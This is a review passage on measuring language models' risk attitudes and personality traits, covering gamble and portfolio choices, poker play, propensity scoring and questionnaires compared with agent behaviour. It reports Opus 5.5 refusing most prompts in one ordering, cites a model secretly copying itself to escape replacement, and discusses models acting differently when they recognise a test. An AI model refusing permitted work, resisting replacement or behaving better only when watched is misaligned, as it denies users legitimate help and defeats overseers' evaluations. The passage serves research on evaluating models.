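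### Predicting choices beyond the basic task

If a model maximizes expected value as a general policy, its choices over 20 points should predict its choices over millions of dollars. Mikaelson and colleagues tested this with gambles that paid either half or one and a half times their expected value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. The prompt stated the expected value, so the models did not have to calculate it.

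GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10 but had a risk premium of about 8% at $10 million, valuing an even chance of $5 million or $15 million at about $9.2 million. The premium rose from about 5% to 15% for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5. Two open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of neutrality throughout. Almost perfect stability in the basic task therefore did not guarantee the same risk attitude at higher stakes. People also become more cautious as real stakes rise, and the frontier models may have learned this from human text.

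Five of nine models also chose differently depending on who would receive the points. Kimi K3's certainty equivalent was 9.60 when it chose for itself and 7.76 when it chose for a person, and Opus's fell from 9.10 to 7.98. GPT-5.6 Sol's was 9.50 for every recipient.

The most demanding check used thirteen realistic scenarios on subjects such as crops, pensions and an AI system's computing power. The researchers first measured how each model responded to gambles of various sizes and spreads without a scenario, then tested whether adding a scenario shifted its choices from that baseline. Only a pension fund scenario shifted the choices of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the baseline predicted these models' choices well in most scenarios. Opus was more cautious than its baseline in nine of the thirteen.

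One of Opus's choices raises doubts about what the score measures. In a scenario about its own autonomy, Opus could either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review or accept a gamble with an even chance of making 80 or 10 that way. It chose the certain 14, although the gamble averaged 45. It explained that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake and that oversight catches its errors. A chooser who sees no benefit in more autonomy can turn down the gamble without being averse to risk. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate a model's attitude to risk from the value it places on the good at stake.

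All these predictions use written choices to forecast other written choices, and nearly all the gambles had even odds. The researchers leave it to future work to test whether the profiles predict what a model does as an agent, such as whether it violates safety rules to complete a task.

### Reading utilities from the scores for "A" and "B"

The basic task takes 550 answers to produce one certainty equivalent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) uses a more direct method for open models, whose weights anyone can download and inspect. The model chooses between two investment portfolios. In the paper's example, portfolio A has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, while portfolio B's are 12% and 20%. The prompt ends with "I choose Option", and the model adds a single token.

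Before it produces a token, a model assigns a numerical score to every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the scores into probabilities:

P(token) = exp(score / τ) / sum of exp(score / τ) over all tokens

Here τ is the temperature, which Buchanan and Foster set to 1. Suppose "A" has a score of 10.0 and "B" a score of 11.1. If we ignore all other tokens, the probability of "B" is exp(11.1) / (exp(10.0) + exp(11.1)), or 0.75. The logarithm of the odds, ln(0.75/0.25), is 1.1, the gap between the scores.

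Economists have long used the same formula for human choices. In the random utility model, each option has a utility plus a random disturbance, and the person picks the option with the highest total. If the disturbances follow a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities follow this formula. Economists have to infer a person's utilities from choices, but Buchanan and Foster read a model's scores directly and interpret them as utilities. The equivalence is purely mathematical and would also hold for a model completing "The capital of France is", so the scores are evidence of a preference only if they vary sensibly from one menu of options to another.

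To estimate risk aversion, the researchers assume that the utility of a portfolio is

V = μ − β × (σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent. If β is zero, only the expected return matters. The higher β is, the more the chooser dislikes risk. For the example menu,

V(A) = 5 − β × (100 + 25) = 5 − 125β

V(B) = 12 − β × (400 + 144) = 12 − 544β

A and B have equal value when 419β = 7, so a chooser with a β of about 0.0167 is indifferent between them. Anyone more risk-averse should take A, and anyone less risk-averse should take B.

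For open models, Buchanan and Foster fit the following equation to as many as 680 menus:

score of "A" − score of "B" = position effect + κ × (V(A) − V(B))

The scale κ measures how strongly a difference in utility moves the scores. Each menu also appears with the portfolios swapped, which separates the effect of position from the effect of content. If "A" leads by 1.5 in one order and trails by 0.5 in the other, the content of the portfolios accounts for 1.0 and the first position for 0.5.

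Researchers generally can't see a closed model's scores, so Buchanan and Foster estimate them from repeated choices, as they would with people. They showed each closed model 400 menus in both orders, 20 times per order, which gave 16,000 choices per model. If a model picks B in 15 of 20 runs, the estimated log-odds of choosing B from that menu are ln(15/5), or about 1.1. They then find the κ and β that make the whole set of choices most probable. A menu where the model picks B all 20 times contributes little, because it shows only that the gap is large.

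### Six tests of consistency

A utility function is a sensible summary only if the choices are consistent. Buchanan and Foster test this in six ways, each with a top score of 1:

- Completeness is the probability that the model answers with one of the labels on offer.
- Reflexivity requires equal probabilities for "A" and "B" when both describe the same portfolio. A model that always picks the same label scores 0.
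- Monotonicity requires the model to favour a portfolio that has both a higher return and a lower risk, which is said to dominate the other.
- Transitivity requires a model that prefers one portfolio to a second, and the second to a third, to prefer the first to the third.
- Continuity requires a point of indifference somewhere along the way as a portfolio changes gradually from worse than a fixed alternative to better.
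- Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the odds between two portfolios to stay the same when the menu gains a third that both of them dominate.

All twelve models score 1 on monotonicity and continuity. The table shows the other four scores, with the estimates of κ and β.

| | Completeness | Reflexivity | Transitivity | Irrelevant alternatives | κ | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.632 | 0.003 |
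| Qwen 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.311 | 0.003 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 | 1.482 | 0.004 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.098 | 0.011 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.996 | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 | 0.249 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.758 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.162 | 0.005 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.970 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.393 | 0.004 |
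| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.964 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.284 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.381 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.488 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 | 1.044 | 0.004 |

Every β is above zero, so by this measure all twelve models are risk-averse. But every β is below 0.0167, so all of them should still favour the riskier portfolio in the example. If portfolio B had a standard deviation of 35% instead of 20%, the point of indifference would fall to about 0.0056. Ministral, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 and GPT-4o should then prefer A, and the other eight should prefer B.

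### Do the choices reveal a stable preference?

The models satisfy dominance and transitivity almost perfectly, but the position of the options and the addition of a worthless third option strongly affect their choices. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 for irrelevant alternatives corresponds to roughly a fifteenfold change in the odds, enough to turn an even split into 94 to 6. When the two portfolios are identical, several models almost always pick the same label.

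Buchanan and Foster argue that the models nevertheless have a fairly stable order of preference, which varies mainly in strength. A model loses nothing by choosing between identical portfolios by position. Among the seven open models, position never decided the choice when one portfolio dominated the other. It decided 14% of choices when a higher return came with higher risk, and 42% when the portfolios had about the same utility. Position therefore matters mostly when a model is nearly indifferent, and averaging over both orders of presentation removes its overall effect. The utility formula also explains 89% to 98% of the variation in the open models' score gaps.

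The formula fits some closed models less well. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, advise researchers to check the fit before interpreting a utility function. They fitted many kinds of utility function to six small models' choices between lotteries. The best function for each model predicted between 60% and 94% of its choices on new lotteries, with the lowest figure for a model trained to reason.

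The perfect scores for dominance also cannot distinguish a risk-neutral chooser from a risk-averse one, because both take the dominant portfolio. Only menus that trade return against risk can reveal a risk attitude, and on those menus position decides one choice in seven. On the example menu, Ministral's estimated utilities favour the riskier portfolio by only 0.22 in log-odds, while its average position effect is 0.38. By these estimates, it should take the riskier portfolio 65% of the time when that portfolio comes first and 46% when it comes second.

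The consistency scores can also mislead in comparisons between models. Llama 3.1 8B does best on reflexivity and irrelevant alternatives partly because all its score gaps are small, as its κ of 0.039 shows. Dividing by κ converts the effect of a third option into units of utility. The average scores then imply a shift of about 4.2 units for Llama and 1.8 for Gemma 4, which reverses their order.

Rewording the prompt is a more serious problem. Buchanan and Foster repeated their estimates for the seven open models with two other prompts that described the same portfolios. Ministral's β fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043 with both, a change more than twenty times its standard error. Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002 with one prompt and 0.0058 with the other. All seven models had a positive β under every prompt, but their ranking changed, with rank correlations of 0.14, 0.57 and −0.04 between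 pairs of prompts.

Llama 3.1 8B causes much of this disagreement, and without it the correlations are between 0.49 and 0.66. Seven models are also too few to estimate the correlations precisely. People's rank order changed between gambling tasks too, but those tasks differed far more than these three prompts do. The results support the claim that all seven models are risk-averse to some degree in this kind of choice, but not a ranking of the models by how risk-averse they are.

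### What one-token answers leave out

In Buchanan and Foster's main experiment, the models answer with a single token and cannot deliberate first. The researchers describe this answer as a model's default preference before it reasons, which is relevant when a model answers a vague instruction directly. AI agents often reason at length before they act, and their final choice may differ from this default.

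When four of the open models explained their reasoning before answering, β fell by nearly half in Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral and rose by about a quarter in Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 8B. The position effect grew in size in all four models and reversed direction in Qwen. In Llama it rose from 0.17 to 2.63, which would increase the first option's share from 54% to 93% when two portfolios are equally good. The reasoning may have committed the model to one option before it reached the final label.

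Buchanan and Foster found risk aversion in every model, while Mikaelson and colleagues found several models close to neutral. Deliberation may also help to explain this difference, though the two studies used different gambles and mostly different models. Both tested Qwen 3 8B, which had the lowest β of Buchanan and Foster's twelve models and was almost exactly neutral in Mikaelson and colleagues' basic task. This is weak evidence for convergent validity.

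### Installing a risk attitude

Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a chosen level of risk aversion. For each training menu, they calculated the gap between the scores for "A" and "B" implied by a target β, then adjusted the weights to bring the model's actual gap closer to it. They also penalized sensitivity to position and to dominated third options. The two targets were 0.0001 (nearly risk-neutral) and 0.0045. On menus not used in training, the estimates of β were 0.000087 and 0.00456, respectively. Reflexivity rose from 0.84 to 0.99 in both versions.

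By these estimates, the original Llama would take the riskier portfolio in the example 53% of the time. The version with the higher target would take it 97% of the time, and the nearly neutral version 99.9%.

The experiment is good evidence that the estimation method works, because it recovered values that the researchers had trained into the models. But they tested the trained models only on portfolios, so Llama may have learned a rule for one type of menu rather than a general attitude to risk. Wang and colleagues also found that further training was the most stable and effective way to change a model's risk preference. Prompts can have large effects too. In their study, an aggressive prompt raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on a risk-tolerance questionnaire from 22.7 to 44.6, and a cautious one lowered it to 15.9.

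Training took less than an hour for one version of Llama and about two and a half hours for the other. As with Kimi's views on decision theory, an estimate of a model's risk aversion therefore holds only for the version tested. A new release can also change the results even if no one tried to change the model's risk attitudes. Claude Opus 5 answered all 17,750 prompts in Mikaelson and colleagues' tests, but its successor, Opus 5.5, refused so many that the researchers excluded it from their analysis. In the autonomy scenario, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first.

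## Risk-taking in poker, and predicting behaviour on new tasks

A poker player repeatedly has to decide whether to risk chips, and a researcher can change the opponents and stakes without changing the rules. This makes poker a convenient test of cross-situational consistency. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play no-limit Texas hold'em: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro.

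Six players start with 1,000 chips each. In every hand, two of them must make bets, called blinds, of 5 and 10 chips. Each player receives two private cards and then folds, calls (matches the current bet) or raises (increases it). More betting follows as up to five shared cards appear. Rong and colleagues measured risk-taking before any shared cards appeared. A model's participation is the share of hands in which it voluntarily puts in chips at that stage, and its raising rate is the share in which it raises.

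### The same models against different opponents

Rong and colleagues ran 30 sessions of 100 hands in each of two conditions. In the first, copies of a single model filled all six seats, and in the second, the six models played one another. Against copies of themselves, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek joined about 18–23% of hands and raised in about 6–15%. GPT joined about 45% and raised in about 21%. Claude and MiMo fell in between.

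At the mixed tables, Qwen, DeepSeek, Claude and MiMo showed no significant change in how often they joined hands or raised. GPT, already the most aggressive player, did both more often, while Gemini, the most cautious, did both less often. The study was large enough to detect fairly small changes, so the non-significant results suggest that any changes in those four models were small. If a model joins 30% of hands and the hands are independent, its average over 30 sessions has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. A change of 3.5 points between conditions would then usually be significant.

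The results are better evidence that the models' rank order is stable than that each model's rate of play is. GPT played more hands than Gemini at both kinds of table, but its rate was 45% only when it played against copies of itself.

The gap may widen simply because both models adjust to their opponents. When GPT moves from a table of GPTs to a mixed table, its opponents fold more often, so it can profit from weaker cards. Gemini moves to a table where opponents bet more, so it has good reason to fold more. This explanation is simpler than Rong and colleagues' comparison to social polarization.

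Within this one game, the measure is very reliable. Suppose the models' true participation rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, which is roughly what a range from 18% to 45% implies. A single session of 100 hands has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so its reliability would be 10² / (10² + 4.6²), or 0.83. Over 30 sessions, reliability would rise to 0.99. But as with a single gamble repeated a hundred times, high reliability here doesn't show whether the models would rank in the same order on another kind of risky decision.

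### When the stakes rise

The researchers then raised the big blind, the larger of the two forced bets, from 10 chips to 50, 100 and 200. Players still started with 1,000 chips, and copies of one model again filled each table. The researchers fitted a straight line through each model's four rates to get its slope, in percentage points per step.

| | Participation | Raising |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.26 | −0.12 |
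| Qwen3.6-Plus | −2.18 | −0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.28 | −3.72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −3.91 | −2.46 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −4.67 | −2.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −4.75 | −3.06 |

Over the three steps, Claude's participation falls by about 14 points and its raising rate by 9. GPT's raising rate falls by 11 points, about half its starting level, but its participation falls by only 7 points, from 45%. Gemini's rates hardly change.

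These slopes look like if-then profiles. When the stakes rise, Claude stays out of more hands, while GPT keeps playing but raises less. On the same assumptions as before, a participation slope has a standard error of about 0.4, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the difference between Claude and GPT, though Claude and MiMo don't clearly differ. The ranking may also depend on the stakes, since a fall of 14 points would take a player from 32% to 18%, close to Gemini's rate.

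A profile also has to recur when it is measured again. Mischel and Shoda tested this by splitting their observations of each child in two, and a researcher could do the same with the poker sessions. Rong and colleagues instead added pressure in a second way, by cutting one player's stack to 500 or 100 chips and leaving the others at 1,000, with ten sessions per condition. The models reacted much as before. Claude, DeepSeek and MiMo played fewer hands, GPT mainly raised less, and Gemini barely changed. This is encouraging, but the two tests overlap, because a player with 100 chips and a big blind of 10 has ten big blinds, the same as in the earlier condition with 1,000 chips and a big blind of 100.

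### Taste for risk or skill at poker

Rong and colleagues call the models' baseline behaviour a trait, and use the phrase "stable trait-level risk preferences" in a heading. The evidence better supports the position in their appendix, where they warn against interpreting the results as stable preferences in the psychological sense.

The study covers one game, so it tests whether a model's risk-taking is consistent across opponents and stakes, but not across kinds of risk. Results from written gambles give some reason to doubt that risk-taking in poker carries over to other tasks. In Mikaelson and colleagues' basic task, newer versions of GPT and Gemini were both almost exactly risk-neutral, whereas the versions in the poker study were at opposite extremes. The poker study also has too few models, only six, to settle the question by correlation. If their poker scores correlated at 0.8 with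 scores on another risk task, the 95% confidence interval would run from about zero to 0.98.

Participation may also reflect how well a model plays. A player who overrates weak cards will join too many hands even without any liking for risk. Raising the blinds makes skill and attitude to risk harder to separate because it changes what good play is. A raise to three big blinds commits 3% of a starting stack at the lowest stakes and 60% at the highest, so a player should play differently even if its attitude to risk stays the same. Folding also loses chips, because the blinds take an average of 1.5% of a starting stack from each player every six hands at the lowest stakes and 30% at the highest. A model that folds more as the blinds rise may be cautious, or it may have failed to account for these losses.

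The game results don't show which models play well. At mixed tables, GPT won 31% of hands and Gemini 8%, but players who join more hands usually win more of them. Gemini's average win was larger, at 163 chips against GPT's 130, but neither figure includes the chips they lost. Rong and colleagues say they did not use these figures to rank the models by skill. A smaller problem is that when a model chose an illegal action, the software recorded a call if calling was legal, so a misunderstanding of the rules could count as participation.

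A separate test of poker knowledge would help distinguish skill from attitude to risk, just as DTBench separates skill in decision theory from attitude. The game logs are public, so others could also compare how the six models play similar cards from the same seat. If GPT and Gemini judged the strength of a hand equally well but GPT still played more borderline hands, a difference in their taste for risk would be a much better explanation.

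### A curve with two sides

A poker player can lose by taking too many risks or too few. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure tendencies, or "propensities" in the paper's terms, for tasks like poker, where success requires a tendency that is neither too strong nor too weak.

Item response theory, the standard psychometric method for relating a person's ability to their chance of answering a question correctly, does not allow for this. A common version is

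P(success) = σ(a × (θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Here θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. More ability always improves the chance, which makes sense for arithmetic but not for risk aversion. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of choosing between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 (worth $15 on average) and a 1% chance of $500 (worth $5 on average). A very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one tries for the $500, so both miss the option with the highest average payoff.

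The researchers therefore give each question an ideal band, from a lower limit l to an upper limit u, and multiply two curves:

P(success) = A × σ(a × (θ − l)) × σ(a × (u − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the tendency. The first curve rises as θ passes the lower limit, and the second falls as θ passes the upper one. The factor A makes the peak equal to 1, and the researchers increase a for narrow bands so that the chance of success is about 50% at each limit. In the example, the band for risk aversion runs from −3 to 1. If a is 1 before that adjustment, a model at −1 always succeeds, a model at 0 succeeds 90% of the time, one at 1 succeeds 54% of the time and one at 2 succeeds 17% of the time. If the upper limit is infinite, a stronger tendency never lowers the chance of success, and the formula becomes the ordinary one for ability.

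The band's midpoint alone would not be enough. A question that only a perfectly neutral model can answer has an extremely narrow band, and a question to which the tendency is irrelevant has an infinitely wide one, but both have a midpoint of 0.

To estimate θ for a model, the researchers used generative AI tools to produce 1,412 easy multiple-choice questions about four tendencies: risk aversion, introversion, preferring red to blue, and ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about). GPT-4.1 used a written scale to assign each question a band. The estimate is the value of θ that makes the model's pattern of right and wrong answers most probable.

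### From prompted tendencies to default ones

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested GPT-4o, o1 and ten open models from six families: Llama, Gemma, Ministral, Qwen, Nemotron and DeepSeek's distilled R1 models. They used system prompts to push each model towards seven levels of each tendency, from −3 to +3, and also tested it without a system prompt. At +2 for risk aversion, for instance, they told the model to take the safer option unless the risky one was vastly better, for example with more than twice the expected value.

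Most models followed the prompts. In eleven of the twelve, the prompted level of risk aversion correlated with the estimated θ at 0.90 or above. The exception was a small Qwen reasoning model, at 0.41. So the method can detect a strong tendency that researchers have deliberately produced, which is different from detecting how cautious a model is by default.

The default results are much harder to interpret. The researchers report a pseudo-R² for each estimate, a measure of fit where 0 normally means that the curve predicts no better than a constant rate of success. With a prompt for the highest level of risk aversion, the pseudo-R² was between 0.81 and 0.86 for every model. With no system prompt, it was 0.12 or less for eleven of the twelve models.

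A score can be right even when the curve fits poorly, because a neutral model should get nearly every question right, which leaves the curve little to explain. But some of the scores look like products of the estimation method. Without a system prompt, GPT-4o has a θ of −1.34, which would make it fairly risk-seeking, and a standard error of only 0.02, but the pseudo-R² is −0.03. The same three figures appear for o1, and for both models again under the neutral prompt, although two different models are unlikely to have risk preferences that match to two decimal places.

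Llama 3.2, the smallest model in the study, behaved differently with a "neutral" system prompt than with none. Its θ for risk aversion was −2.79 without a system prompt and +1.33 with a prompt that told it to have no systematic preference. It also appeared more risk-seeking without a system prompt than with one that told it to seek as much risk as possible (−0.27). A small model may have trouble following the instructions or understanding the questions, so these results could reflect its ability rather than its attitude to risk.

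Default tendencies also differ less than prompted ones. Nine of the twelve default scores for risk aversion lie between −0.23 and 1.10, while the strongest prompts moved most models below −2 or above +2. Since reliability depends on how much the subjects differ, a test that easily separates −2 from +2 may still be poor at separating 0.1 from 0.8.

A newer set of tests has a related weakness. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to 28 propensities, including risk aversion, cooperativeness and need for power. GPT-4o wrote 8,376 questions, each with an intended band, and GPT-5.1 then judged each question's band without seeing the intended one. Both limits of GPT-5.1's band matched the intended limits exactly for 30.5% of questions and were within one level for 83.2%.

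Agreement was worst in the range where models' default tendencies are most likely to fall. On questions meant to separate a neutral model from a mildly biased one, GPT-5.1 chose the intended band only about 8% of the time, compared with more than half the time on questions that separate strong from extreme bias. The battery has not yet produced a score for any AI system, so Romero and colleagues have shown only how consistently two models interpret the scales. They also acknowledge that further testing is needed to show that similar constructs, such as need for power and valuing power, are distinct.

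### Predicting answers on held-out tasks

A useful measure should also predict behaviour on tasks that were not used to create it. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained a program to predict which questions a model would get right. One version used 18 features of each question, such as how much logical reasoning or background knowledge it required. Another also used the question's propensity bands.

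They scored the predictions by AUROC rather than by the percentage that were correct. Suppose we pick at random one question that the model answered correctly and one that it got wrong. AUROC is the probability that the program rated the model as more likely to get the first one right. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

The first test used 360 questions, half of which had no answer in the accompanying text, so a model that always answers would get that half wrong. Prompts made the models reluctant to answer, neutral or overconfident. Adding the bands for ultracrepidarianism raised the average AUROC by just under 0.02, to about 0.69. The gain was about as large under the neutral prompt as under the others, which is some evidence that the bands are useful even when the prompt doesn't make the model reluctant or overconfident.

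The second test is more relevant to default behaviour. It used twelve models and six existing benchmarks, none of which was designed to measure propensities; they included law-school and civil-service entrance questions. When the program predicted answers on a benchmark it had not seen in training, adding the bands raised AUROC by 0.019 on average, which means it ranked about 19 more pairs correctly out of every 1,000. Prediction improved for ten of the twelve models. When the program had trained on other questions from the same benchmarks, the average gain was only 0.0015, which could easily be chance.

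These gains are real but small, and they support a narrower claim than the one in the paper's abstract, which is that propensities estimated on one benchmark predict behaviour on held-out tasks. As the paper describes the method, the program used the bands of the questions, not the θ scores of the models. The results therefore show that knowing which tendencies help or hurt on a question improves prediction, but not that a model with a high score for risk aversion will be more cautious on a new task. A researcher could test that by estimating θ for many unprompted models and checking whether it predicts which of them fail new questions where caution hurts performance.

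### From written scenarios to agents with tools

Even a successful test of this kind would predict written answers from other written answers. Companies increasingly deploy models as agents, with software around the model, called a scaffold, that gives it tools, memory and a stream of information. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a model's answers about hypothetical scenarios are unlikely to represent what an agent built on it will do. They describe four differences:

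- *Inputs.* A questionnaire gives a short description that highlights the moral issue. An agent has to find the important facts among emails, files and chat messages.
- *Outputs.* A questionnaire usually offers a few fixed answers. An agent can combine many small actions, each of which may look harmless.
- *Interaction.* An agent sees the results of its actions and adapts over many steps, while a questionnaire normally ends after one answer.
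- *Internal processing.* The scaffold may prompt the model to plan and let it store information for later, which can change its choices.

In their main illustration, a questionnaire tells a model that its company will replace it tomorrow and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent in the same position might see only a cheerful email about an update, among emails about lunch plans and a fire-safety policy. It would have to realize that the update concerned it and think of copying itself without being prompted.

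The evidence that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite varies in how directly it supports this argument. Some of it concerns ability, such as a scaffold that raised a model's success on a number puzzle from about 7% to 74%. This shows that scaffolds matter, but a more capable agent doesn't necessarily have different tendencies. Comparisons of the same model in chat and as an agent are more relevant. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models which usually refuse harmful requests in a chat often carry them out as agents. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a misaligned model given standard safety training behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

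These comparisons show a change in level, but the models' rank order could still stay the same. If so, a chat test might help a company choose the safest of several models, but it would mislead a regulator who needed to know how often they cause harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that whether answers carry over to agents is still an open empirical question.

The held-out results provide little evidence about whether written tests predict how agents behave. All six benchmarks consist of written questions, so the small gain is evidence only of generalization between written tasks. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues leave agents to future work, as do Romero and colleagues. Poker is somewhat closer to an agent's task, since each bet affects the rest of the hand. But the models had no tools, could only fold, call or raise, and received each decision as a fresh prompt describing the state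 of the game. A direct test would give many model configurations both a written scenario and a realistic agent task, then check whether the results agree in level and in rank order.

### When a model recognizes a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes that someone is testing it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young list this recognition, called evaluation awareness, among the reasons behaviour in one situation may not carry over to another. Hartshorne and May faced the same problem, so they let the schoolchildren believe that nobody would find out.

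Evaluation awareness affects validity but need not reduce reliability. In an invented example, a model takes an unauthorized risk in 10% of cases when it thinks it is in a test, and in 40% when it doesn't. If it recognizes the test in 80% of runs, the measured rate will be

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%

If it wrongly suspects a test in 5% of real tasks, its rate in use will be

0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 40% = 38.5%

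Repeating the test would only give a more precise estimate of the 16%. Recognizing a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves, since otherwise the two rates would be equal. If recognition lowered every model's rate by the same amount, the models' ranking would stay the same. The ranking would change if some models recognized tests more often than others or reacted to them more strongly.

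Every prompt in the poker study described the game as a benchmark simulation and said that it was "not a real-money decision". Rong and colleagues included this wording so that the models would not refuse to gamble. All six models received the same wording, so it can't explain the differences between them unless they reacted to it differently. But the study measured only how the models play when they are told that no real money is at stake. Repeating some sessions with a prompt that presents the stakes as real would show how much that matters, at least for models that believe the prompt.

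## General trait questionnaires compared with observed behaviour

Researchers often assess a model's general dispositions with a personality questionnaire written for people. The model rates statements such as "I am the life of the party" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Its ratings produce a score for each of the Big Five, the traits that personality psychologists most often use: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Models can answer these questionnaires very consistently, but several studies have found that the scores poorly predict what the models do.

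### Personas as respondents

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) contains the strongest favourable evidence, from a study of 18 models in the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. A later version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*.

To get many subjects from one model, the researchers put a short biography before each statement and told the model to answer in a way that matched it. One biography describes someone who loves mushroom ravioli and works in an animal shelter. They combined 50 biographies with five ways of introducing the statement and five ways of presenting the answer scale, which gave 1,250 simulated respondents per model. Each respondent answered two Big Five questionnaires, of 300 and 44 items, and 11 tests of related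 qualities such as aggression and creativity. The researchers gave the model each item separately.

Models trained to follow instructions did well. For the 62-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM, reliability coefficients averaged in the mid to high 0.90s. For a PaLM model of the same size without that training, Cronbach's alpha ranged from −0.55 to 0.67. Alpha is negative when items that should rise together tend to move in opposite directions. Scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.90 on average for GPT-4o and the largest Flan-PaLM, compared with 0.05 for the PaLM model without instruction training. The criterion for discriminant validity was that these correlations exceed those between different traits by at least 0.40 on average. The gap was 0.48 for GPT-4o and 0.51 for the largest Flan-PaLM.

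But all the variance in these figures comes from the prompts. GPT-4o gives the animal-shelter worker much the same personality on both questionnaires, which does not show whether GPT-4o is more agreeable than Llama 2 when neither has a biography. Both questionnaires also use self-ratings of similar statements. Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on a continuum, with validity requiring agreement between methods that are as different as possible, so an agreement of 0.90 between these questionnaires is closer to reliability.

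Serapio-García and colleagues recognized the second problem and tried a different method. They told the largest model in each of four families to be, for example, "extremely" anxious or "a bit" talkative, using 2,250 prompts that covered nine levels of each trait. Under the same prompts, the models answered questionnaires and wrote social media posts, and software estimated personality from the posts. Questionnaire scores correlated with these estimates at 0.67 on average, while the comparable figure for people is 0.38.

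The prompt alone could produce the 0.67 correlation between questionnaire scores and posts, because it set the character for both. The level of the trait in the prompt correlated with the posts at between 0.68 and 0.82, depending on the model, and with questionnaire scores at 0.80 or more for nearly all models. If these two correlations were 0.77 and 0.85, and nothing else linked the scores, the questionnaire and the posts would correlate at 0.77 × 0.85, or about 0.65. The comparison is rough, since the 0.67 also covers prompts aimed at other traits. The experiment is good evidence that a capable model can play a character consistently in two formats. A company that sells a chatbot with a chosen personality could use the method to check its prompt, but could not use the result to predict how the model behaves without such a prompt.

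### Scores compared with behaviour in tasks

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared self-reports with behaviour that is further removed from the questionnaire's wording. They gave 12 instruction-trained models a Big Five questionnaire and a self-regulation questionnaire, using three system prompts, three temperatures and three runs of each combination. The models then took tests adapted from psychology:

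- a version of the Columbia Card Task, as a measure of risk-taking;
- an association test that checks whether a model pairs one social group's names with favourable words;
- factual questions on which the model states its confidence and later reviews it, which gave two measures of honesty;
- moral dilemmas that the model answers alone and again after a user has disagreed, as a measure of sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's opinion.

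Studies of people suggested which links to expect between traits and behaviour, such as more risk-taking among extraverts. In models, only about 24% of the links between traits and task behaviour were statistically significant. Of these, 52% had the same direction as in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. The largest models did somewhat better, but only Qwen3 235B was clearly above chance, with 82% of the links in the expected direction.

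Giving models an agreeable persona strongly raised their agreeableness scores but had no detectable effect on sycophancy. A prompt that makes a model sound agreeable may therefore leave its choices unchanged, though one null result is limited evidence for this. In Serapio-García and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, personas greatly changed the posts that models wrote.

The study is weaker evidence about differences between models. Han and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each model, relating its trait scores to its behaviour across prompts, temperatures and runs. If a model's scores hardly vary, they can't predict its behaviour, so stable self-reports would themselves produce weak links. The direction test also requires traits and behaviour to be related in the same direction as in people. If extraverted models consistently took fewer risks, the questionnaire would predict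 risk-taking well and still fail the test. The card task is also a demanding criterion, since questionnaires and gambling tasks correlated at only 0.06 in Frey and colleagues' human data.

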